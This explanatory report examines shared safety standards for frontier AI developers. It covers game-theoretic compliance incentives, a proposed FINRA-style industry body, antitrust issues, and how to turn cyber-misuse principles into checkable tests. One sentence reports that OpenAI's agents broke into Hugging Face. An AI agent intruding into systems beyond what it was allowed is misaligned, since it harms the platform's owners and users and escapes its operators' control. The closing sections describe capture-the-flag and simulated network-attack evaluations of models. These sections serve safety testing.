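# Shared safety standards as a criterion for companies that develop AI

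## What a safety standard is and what a company would use it for

A safety standard is a written set of safety requirements that many companies apply in the same way. Makers of cars, toys and electrical goods have followed such standards for generations. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence still mostly follow their own rules when they decide what to train, what to test for and when to release. Several of those companies, along with governments and researchers, now propose a common standard for all of them. An important question is whether such a standard could serve as a criterion that settles what a company trains, tests, releases or holds back.

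These systems are usually called *frontier AI*, a term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, loosely, the companies that develop them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counted Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025, but under the one-year rule all three no longer qualify. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would make safety standards for frontier AI mandatory, but it has yet to set the thresholds that determine which companies and models the standards cover, according to the law firm Piper Alderman in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

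### A familiar standard: the bicycle helmet

Every bicycle helmet sold in the United States has to meet the same federal standard. The agency in charge, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), describes the main test in its guide *Bicycle Helmets*. A tester fits the helmet on a dummy head containing an accelerometer, then drops the head along a rail or guide wire onto an anvil. The helmet fails if any sample, under any test condition, shows a peak acceleration above 300 g (300 times the acceleration of free fall). The straps may stretch by at most 30 mm, and the rider must be able to see at least 105 degrees to either side.

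"A helmet should protect the rider's head" is a *principle*. It describes what someone should achieve and leaves open what counts as achieving it. "Peak acceleration shall not exceed 300 g" is a *requirement*, specific enough that an outside person with the evidence could tell whether the maker had met it. The drafting rules of ISO and IEC, the two big international standards organisations, treat requirements (worded with "shall") separately from recommendations (worded with "should"). ISO/IEC 17007, which ISO (2026) published in a new edition, gives guidance on drafting standards and similar documents so that an assessor can later check something against them.

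Much of what companies have signed on AI consists of principles. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that runs policy conferences, published ten of them after a meeting of AI leaders with King Charles III. According to the Associated Press article *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, one is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design." Few people would object to this principle, and it would be very hard to prove that a company had broken it.

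A second distinction, independent of the first, is between outcome standards and process standards. An *outcome standard* sets a result that the product must reach. The 300 g limit is one, and the manufacturer can use any foam to meet it. A *process standard* sets out how a company must organise its work. For the same factory, it might require a named safety manager, written test records and a yearly review. All of these can be checked, but the factory could comply fully and still make a poor helmet. Process standards are attractive where nobody yet knows how to measure the result. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, is a process standard. An outcome standard for AI might set a maximum rate at which a model may give help with building a weapon when testers try a fixed set of tricks on it.

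A safety standard can be voluntary or legally binding. American helmet makers could once choose among several voluntary standards. After Congress passed the Children's Bicycle Helmet Safety Act in 1994, the Consumer Product Safety Commission took requirements from one or more of those standards and made them binding on all bicycle helmets in its *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1998). The label "international standard" does not guarantee that a product is safe. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* lists the World Trade Organization's six principles for deciding which standards deserve the label. Several of them, such as openness, impartiality and consensus, concern how a standard is drafted.

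### Terms from the AI debate

A *safety framework* is a company's own published document on how it will handle dangerous models. It states the company's *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger specified safeguards or a halt, and what the company will do when a model reaches one. Even a framework with precise requirements is not a shared standard, because one company wrote it for itself and can rewrite it. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that a company was not legally required to make. A recent example is the ten principles of December 2026, whose signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

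An *audit* is an outside check of whether a company's claims are true and whether it meets its requirements. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors of frontier AI need access to non-public information, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential. *Certification* is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or an organisation meets a named standard, so its usefulness depends largely on that standard. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Completing a general checklist is not enough, because the developer has to make the argument for the specific system and setting. A *self-regulatory body* is an organisation through which an industry sets and enforces rules on its own members, with or without government supervision. American brokerage firms have one, the Financial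 Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which often comes up in discussions of AI.

### Target, gate and evidence

A company can use a safety standard in three ways. Engineers can treat it as a *target* to design towards. Managers can treat it as a *gate*, and not start a training run or release a model until the standard is met. The company can also present compliance as *evidence* to customers, insurers, investors and regulators who cannot see inside the company. A helmet maker can use one number for all three purposes. Its engineers adjust the foam until the reading falls below 300 g, its managers drop a design that cannot get there, and its customers can rely on the claim that the helmet complies. With AI, a standard that serves one of these purposes is much more likely to fail at another.

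A company that uses a safety standard as a gate may need to apply it earlier than public release. Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise even when a company never offers a model to the public, so they want auditors to look at internal use and information security as well. A company might therefore need one gate before a large training run, another before its own staff use the model, and a third before customers get it. Passing the third would show little about whether the company should have started the training run or let its staff use the model.

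The use that California's lawmakers have developed furthest is providing evidence to outsiders. The state's 2025 frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, lets companies design their own risk practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and it gives government bodies power to verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends this approach on the grounds that rules made too early may lock in the wrong policy and rules made too late may leave people exposed, so the state should first generate better evidence. This argument is reasonable, and disclosure may also make companies more careful, since nobody likes to publish an embarrassing result. But disclosure alone still leaves the company to decide whether to release a model.

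Suppose a company promises to publish a test report with each new model. In the latest report, it states that the model completed 40 percent of a set of simulated computer break-ins, and it describes the method well enough for other experts to repeat the test. This gives customers and officials real evidence about the model. But the company never set a score at which it would hold a model back, so it could have released the model with a score of 10 percent or 90 percent and still kept its promise.

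Real texts have the same gap. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, was signed in Paris by nine governments and nine companies on 9 November 2026. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, so that readers can compare them. The developers among them also committed to fail-safe mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. The declaration requires these developers to have the mechanisms, but it sets no test result at which they must use them.

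Using a standard as a target can also weaken it as evidence. Once engineers design towards a known test, a good result may reflect preparation for the test more than the product's safety. The helmet rule guards against this by failing a helmet if testers can make it fail under any permitted combination of impact site, anvil type, order of blows and conditioning (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). The agency looks for the worst case, which may differ from helmet to helmet, so a maker gains nothing by strengthening only one spot. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI audits, with criteria that developers cannot game and auditors who are free to choose their own measures instead of validating the company's.

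### Five conditions for a working criterion

In this report, a standard is a *working criterion* if it is checkable, valid, decisive, common and current. These five conditions are the report's own and do not come from any law or standards body. A standard that fails one of them may still be useful as a target or as evidence.

A standard is *checkable* if two competent assessors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. Two laboratories that each have a dummy head can reach the same verdict, but two experts asked whether a model is "transparent by design" probably could not. If the experts disagreed, neither could show that the other was wrong.

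A standard is *valid* if meeting it makes harm less likely. A checkable standard is not necessarily valid, since the same two laboratories would agree even more closely about the helmet's weight, which doesn't show how well it protects the head. The link between test results and safety is much less secure for AI than for helmets, where it is easy to see why a gentler stop protects the head. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues named "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" as a reason for drawing on many kinds of evidence at once. An AI standard can be checkable without being valid because the properties of a model that are easiest to count may not be the ones that cause harm.

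A standard is *decisive* if failing it changes what the company would otherwise have done. The company delays the model, retrains it, restricts who may use it, or gives it up. A legal penalty can make a standard decisive, and so can a rule that a board actually follows, but a promise backed by neither depends on the goodwill of people under pressure to ship. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments in the Paris text.

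To be *common*, the standard has to bind the company's rivals too. A developer that holds back a model alone may lose customers to a rival that releases one, and will be tempted to interpret its own rules more loosely next time. Existing promises each cover only some developers. Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, and neither did the governments of the United States and China. Both companies signed a separate accord with the White House, whose other signatories, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), are SpaceX, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Of these six companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic also signed in Paris.

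The last condition is that the standard stays *current*, which means that those who maintain it revise it before the systems outgrow it. This is easier for helmet regulators because heads do not change, and the CPSC's guide still gives the 300 g limit from the 2012 edition of the federal code. AI systems change constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold. Bommasani and colleagues ask lawmakers to plan for replacing a measure altogether, as well as for updating the number attached to it. Revision gets harder as more parties have to agree. The helmet standard took almost four years to go from act of Congress to final rule, and AI can change a great deal in that time. ChatGPT was released only about four years before the AI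 principles of December 2026.

### From 2023 to 2026

Efforts to write common rules for frontier AI began with voluntary pledges. Seven companies made pledges at the White House in July 2023, and a larger group did so at the Seoul summit in May 2024. California passed its disclosure law in September 2025. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body backed by the US government, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a body modelled on FINRA but without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Paris declaration followed on 9 November, and Australia's plan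 for mandatory standards came a day later. On 3 December the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

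## The case for one standard shared by rival companies

The argument for a common standard is mostly economic. Safety rules take up a developer's time and computing power and reduce its sales, and a company will struggle to keep them if its rivals do not bear the same burden. When OpenAI called for common standards on 30 November 2026, it pointed to the competitive disadvantage it had suffered from pausing the training and testing of its strongest models in September to improve their safety and security, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when the argument holds.

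### Why a company might skip the standard

Suppose two companies, A and B, have agreed to test every new model for two months before release. Each can run the tests or skip them. If both run them, each gets a payoff of 3, which reflects everything the company cares about, including its profits and its risk of an accident. If only one skips them, it reaches customers first and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both skip them, neither gains a lead and both face a higher risk of an accident, so each gets 2.

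If B keeps the standard, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by skipping it. If B skips it, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by skipping it. A gains 1 by skipping the standard whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both companies therefore skip it and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Promising to keep the standard does not solve it, because a company that fully trusts its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

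A penalty can remove the incentive to skip the standard. Suppose an inspector has probability *p* of catching a company that skips, and a company that is caught loses *F*. Skipping gains the company 1 but loses it *p* × *F* on average, so keeping the standard is at least as good once *p* × *F* reaches 1, and better above that. If the inspector catches half of all violations, a penalty of 2 is enough. If the inspector catches one in ten, the penalty has to be 10, which is more than a company can earn in this game. Heavier fines therefore cannot fully make up for weak inspection. A company that skips alone has only 4 to lose, so even a penalty that takes everything works only if the chance of detection is at least one in four. If its rival skips as well, it has only 2 to lose, and the chance has to be at least one in two.

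The companies will also face each other again when their next models are ready, so the threat of retaliation can partly replace a penalty. Suppose each company keeps the standard until the other skips, and then skips in every later round. A company that skips first gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, when it gets 2 instead of 3. It does better by keeping the standard if it values each round more than half as much as the one before. But the threat works only if the rival would notice the violation, and a company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead may not care much about later rounds.

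### When an agreement is enough

Now suppose each company gets 4 when they keep the standard together, perhaps because customers trust the whole industry more. A company that skips it alone gets only 3, because an accident could erase much of its lead. The other payoffs stay the same.

| Company A | Company B | A's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
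| keeps | keeps | 3 | 4 |
| skips | keeps | 4 | 3 |
| keeps | skips | 1 | 1 |
| skips | skips | 2 | 2 |

If B keeps the standard, A now also prefers to keep it, since 4 is more than 3. If B skips, A still prefers to skip. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will keep the standard with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) from keeping it and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from skipping. Keeping it is better when *q* is above one half. An agreement without penalties can therefore be enough if it convinces each company that the other will probably comply. Inspections would still be useful, mainly to reassure each company that the other is complying.

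Trust gets harder as the number of companies grows. Six companies have signed the White House accord, so each has five rivals. Suppose one company skipping the standard spoils the result for the rest, and each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping it. The chance that all five keep it is then about 59 percent, just high enough to make keeping it worthwhile for a company. If each rival's chance is 80 percent, the chance that all five keep the standard falls to about 33 percent, and even a company that would like a common standard does better to skip it.

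### Which game the companies are in

Whether rival companies follow a shared safety standard depends on how much a company gains by skipping it, who bears the losses from an accident, and how easily rivals can see a violation.

The gain looks large. Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* noted that Anthropic's prospectus for investors also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. This warning is somewhat credible because a company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus.

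There is also some evidence that caution can benefit a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he called a "race to the top". If this worked well enough, it would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Amodei reports that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that some candidates name a practice only to fit in. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares were up more than 10 percent in trading on the day Amodei announced it, though it is hard to know whether the delay contributed, because the shares had fallen the week before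 and index funds had to buy the stock that day.

I find Anthropic's own waiting period more telling.

Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might well behave like this, accepting a short delay alone and a longer one only if its rivals have to wait too. But Anthropic may just want to test a short wait first, and a company asking for a law has a reason to stress how much it loses by acting alone.

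The companies' situation is closer to a stag hunt if an accident mostly hurts the company that skipped the tests, and closer to a prisoner's dilemma if the harm falls on rivals and the public. Amodei seems to expect a lot of harm to outsiders. Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that he wrote that the "defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk. For evidence of how much harm the responsible company bears, researchers could look at what happened to OpenAI's sales, insurance costs and legal bills after its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

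Violations are hard to see from outside. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training run or will see the day it starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough. So a penalty would rarely deter anyone, and rivals would have little reason to trust each other's promises.

Companies' incentives to comply may differ between parts of the same standard. A company that protects its model files against theft also protects its investment, so an agreement on security might hold without penalties. An agreement to delay by several months in a close race looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma.

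### Plans for an industry body

*Standards for AI Governance* (2019), by Peter Cihon, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early case for using standards to coordinate AI developers. Cihon argued that bodies such as ISO already know how to get experts from many countries to agree. Other institutions can then enforce a nominally voluntary standard, for example when a government writes it into law or a customer requires it in a contract. He also noted that leading AI laboratories were absent from the committees drafting AI standards. Some of those laboratories now want to set up a standards body of their own.

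In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an American body that would vet frontier models before release. It could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). Hassabis expected industry to provide most of its funding, because the body would have to attract top technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests need (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). He left open whether it should be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation (ETV Bharat).

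Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since worked on a version without government oversight, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They were discussing a standards body before Amodei called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) revealed the plan for the new body on 24 September.

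The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn summarised that plan in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026). The body would support outside tests of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some frontier models, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources for the growing workload. The group had also not decided who could join. People familiar with the plan did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.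 Stan noted that the body's enforcement powers were still unknown. Unless the members agree on some enforcement powers, *F* in the prisoner's dilemma will be little more than the harm from a bad reputation.

Two accounts differ slightly on why the companies gave up on government oversight, though both could be true. 李 reports that a White House plan for a public-private regulator stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government got more involved. According to Stan, a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

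As of early December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have launched the Standards Authority. One news aggregator dates a launch to October, but no known statement from the companies confirms it. OpenAI was still proposing common standards on 30 November. It also supports the Appia Foundation, a separate effort that plans to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can use, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

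OpenAI's November essay outlines what a shared standard might contain. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare models, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. It has published its own progress on this measure although it considers the figures competitively sensitive, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A common measure would make violations easier to spot because companies could tell when a rival had passed a threshold. But companies would have to test their models on the same text, since some texts are easier to predict than others.

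### How FINRA enforces its rules

FINRA, the model for these plans, has powers that the Standards Authority would lack. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the American public to join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. FINRA inspects its members, who fund it through fees. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and it can bar individual brokers from the industry. The law does not let non-members deal with the public, so an expelled firm loses almost everything it could have gained by breaking the rules.

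The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA has to submit its rule changes to the SEC, which can reject them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm under a fast-track procedure until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought that a private body probably could not put a firm out of business without government review.

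A developer expelled by the Standards Authority could still sell its models. Customers, insurers and governments could make expulsion more damaging by refusing to deal with non-members, but they would first have to trust the Authority's judgement.

### The record in chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical industry's trade association launched a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members committed to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In the early years, the association relied on members to report their own progress and had no explicit sanctions for those that fell behind.

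In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. They took the toxic emissions that American plants reported to the federal government from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared firms in the same line of business, adjusting for size. Firms that joined the program already tended to pollute more than comparable firms. King and Lenox found no sign that members then improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

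Firms chose whether to join, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised experiment. The programme may also have raised expectations for the whole industry, which would make its effect look smaller. It may have worked better against accidents than against pollution. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found fewer accidents at plants whose owners took part. This fits the two games quite well, because a company suffers much of the damage when its plant explodes, while its neighbours suffer most of the harm from its emissions. The company therefore has more to gain by skipping the rules on pollution than the rules on accidents.

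Nuclear power is an example that supports a shared standard. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect each plant about every two years, and INPO then grades it. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

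In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees attributed INPO's influence partly to the utilities' fear that an accident at one plant would turn the public against all of them. That made their situation more like a stag hunt. INPO still needed the government's backing. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. Its pressure helped bring about a change of management only after the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had slept on duty and shut the plant down in 1987. American reactors became safer during INPO's first decades, but the government was also tightening its oversight, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed.

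AI companies may share the utilities' fear, since a serious accident at one developer could bring strict rules for everyone. But most utilities in 1979 served separate regions, so they had little reason to hide good methods from each other, and none could take over the market by starting a reactor a few weeks early.

### Standards set by government

Unlike an industry body, a government can make membership compulsory and impose penalties. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed government-set standards in August 2026, and Senator Maria Cantwell did so in October. On 30 November, Amodei set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

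Under Amodei's proposal, developers would assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a training run, internal use or a release, but only through a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions. Developers would have to give outside evaluators roughly the access their own employees have. To tie the pace of development to safety, the government could also stop a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

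The federal rules would be a minimum, and states could pass stricter ones. Companies would also remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This liability is sensible because it gives companies a reason to address dangers the standard misses.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have said that AI will be a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Some critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

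Australia's planned law would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, and a new regulator would enforce it with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman. The law would depend on developers wanting access to the Australian market. A developer could still decide to leave, and would lose much less than by leaving the United States.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules. Amodei proposes blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with remote access to data centres, so that American companies have time to be careful. A rival outside the agreement matters less if it is too far behind to take the lead. How long China stays behind depends on how well the export controls work, and a slower pace in America would make it easier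 for China to catch up.

### Capture, open models and antitrust

Some critics fear that the biggest companies will write the standard to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown could help the leader stay in front. Fixed costs can also favour large companies. A $10 million test costs a company with $10 billion in sales 0.1 percent of its revenue, but costs one with $50 million in sales 20 percent.

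Supporters can answer that careful design reduces this danger. A standard that applies only above a capability threshold would cost most start-ups nothing. The body could also publish its drafts and, as FINRA does, give outsiders more board seats than the industry. This answer is good enough for companies far from the frontier, but weaker for a company that is about to reach the threshold and would have to follow rules its larger rivals wrote.

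Developers of open models object more specifically to standards that would require them to monitor every user or cut off access. They publish a model's trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify it, and they cannot withdraw it afterwards. Such standards would therefore rule out all open models, even harmless ones. Drafters could avoid this by writing outcome standards and testing what people can do with a model after modifying it. A dangerous open model might still fail, but because of the danger and not because of how its developer released it.

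If the standard instead left these developers out, they could skip the tests without breaking any promise, and the companies inside the agreement would still be tempted to skip them too. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. That could work where a company suffers most of the harm from its own accidents, but a company would still be tempted to skip an expensive test when most of the harm would fall on other people.

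Antitrust law could also be an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to use the same safety test would usually be legal, but an agreement to hold back new products looks much more like what the law was written to stop. Safety is not an automatic defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the society's ban on competitive bidding, which it had defended by arguing that low bids could lead to dangerous buildings.

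Antitrust law treats ordinary standard-setting more gently. A 2004 law requires courts to weigh the benefits of a standards organisation's work against the harm to competition, and it limits the damages the organisation may have to pay. But it protects only organisations with open and balanced procedures, not the companies on their committees. Those companies can abuse the process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit.

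Government supervision offers stronger protection from antitrust liability. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held the exchange liable under antitrust law for cutting off two outside dealers without a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let the exchange fix commission rates because the SEC supervised them. The Standards Authority would have no such supervisor under the plan reported in September, so its members would probably need Congress to act before they could safely use it to coordinate a slowdown.

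## Turning a safety principle into a requirement that can be checked

An industry body or government that writes a safety standard has to turn general aims into requirements that can be checked. Most developers would probably sign a rule such as "do not release a model that gives serious help to cyber attackers", but it is not yet checkable, because two honest companies could test the same model and disagree about whether its help was serious. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds that are checkable in this sense.

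Making the principle checkable takes a series of decisions. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through many of them for cyberattacks. They start with the harm, choose tasks that can stand in for it, and then decide how to run and score those tasks.

### The harm and the attacker

A cyberattack can mean a teenager defacing a school website or a foreign intelligence service shutting down a power grid, so Goemans and colleagues specify who attacks, what the attacker does, and what the target is. In their main example, a person with some technical knowledge but no hacking expertise looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. A model gives this person too much help if it raises them to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

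Goemans and colleagues advise companies to test the easiest harmful attacks first, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but it could miss a model that helps experts with one difficult step and is little use to beginners. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of attack and found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped weak or strong attackers more.

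A company with millions of consumer accounts might worry most about beginners, and one that sells mainly to security firms about experts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's threshold refers to a moderately skilled attacker, while Microsoft's also covers low-skilled ones. Suppose the drafters settle on an attacker with basic technical training who wants to steal data from a company with weak defences.

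### The route from the model to the harm

This attacker could ask the model for advice and do the hacking personally, or give the model hacking tools and let it carry out the attack. To test the first route, a company can compare how well people do with and without the model. Such experiments are expensive, and volunteers may not try as hard as criminals. Automated tests of the second route are cheaper and easier to repeat, but they don't show how much the model helps a person who stays involved. Companies could reasonably start with either.

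A model can also do harm by making attacks more frequent. Murray and colleagues estimate yearly damage from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose 100 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $20 million a year. If a model lets each criminal make 50 attempts, the expected damage rises to $100 million, even though the success rate is still 2 percent.

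The drafters also have to decide what to compare the model with. Amazon's threshold counts only the help a model gives beyond what other public tools and research already provide. This seems fair, since blocking a model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but it can let damage build up across releases. If the limit is a 15 percent increase and each new model raises the damage by 10 percent over what attackers could do just before its release, no company ever breaks the limit, yet after five releases the damage is up by 61 percent. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, raise the related worry that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

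A fixed baseline, such as the damage in the year before the standard took effect, would prevent this creep, but it could eventually block a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have. The drafters can avoid the problem by setting a limit on what the model itself can do, whatever else is available.

### The ability and the test

Many cyber tests are *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Scoring is simple because the model either finds the text or doesn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses these challenges. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level ones. No model could solve any of those before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

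But each challenge tests one skill, and a data thief has to combine many. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and copy sensitive data out of a protected database. It uses the hacking tools in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

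Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 runs. The simulated network has no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to, but that this test couldn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. A company worried about poorly secured hospitals might accept this test, but one worried about banks would want a harder one. AISI plans to build networks with active defences.

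The drafters then have to choose a scoring rule. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview would pass if the rule fails models that finish more than half their runs, but not if it fails models that average 20 steps or more. The first rule is reasonable because an unfinished attack steals no data, and the second because a human accomplice might be able to complete the last ten steps.

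Test results also depend on how many *tokens* (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) the model can use. AISI allowed up to 100 million for each run of the network attack, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached this limit. For a set of shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million. This keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges. For a safety limit, it would be better to allow as many tokens as the chosen attacker could plausibly afford.

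### When the scoring and set-up decide the verdict

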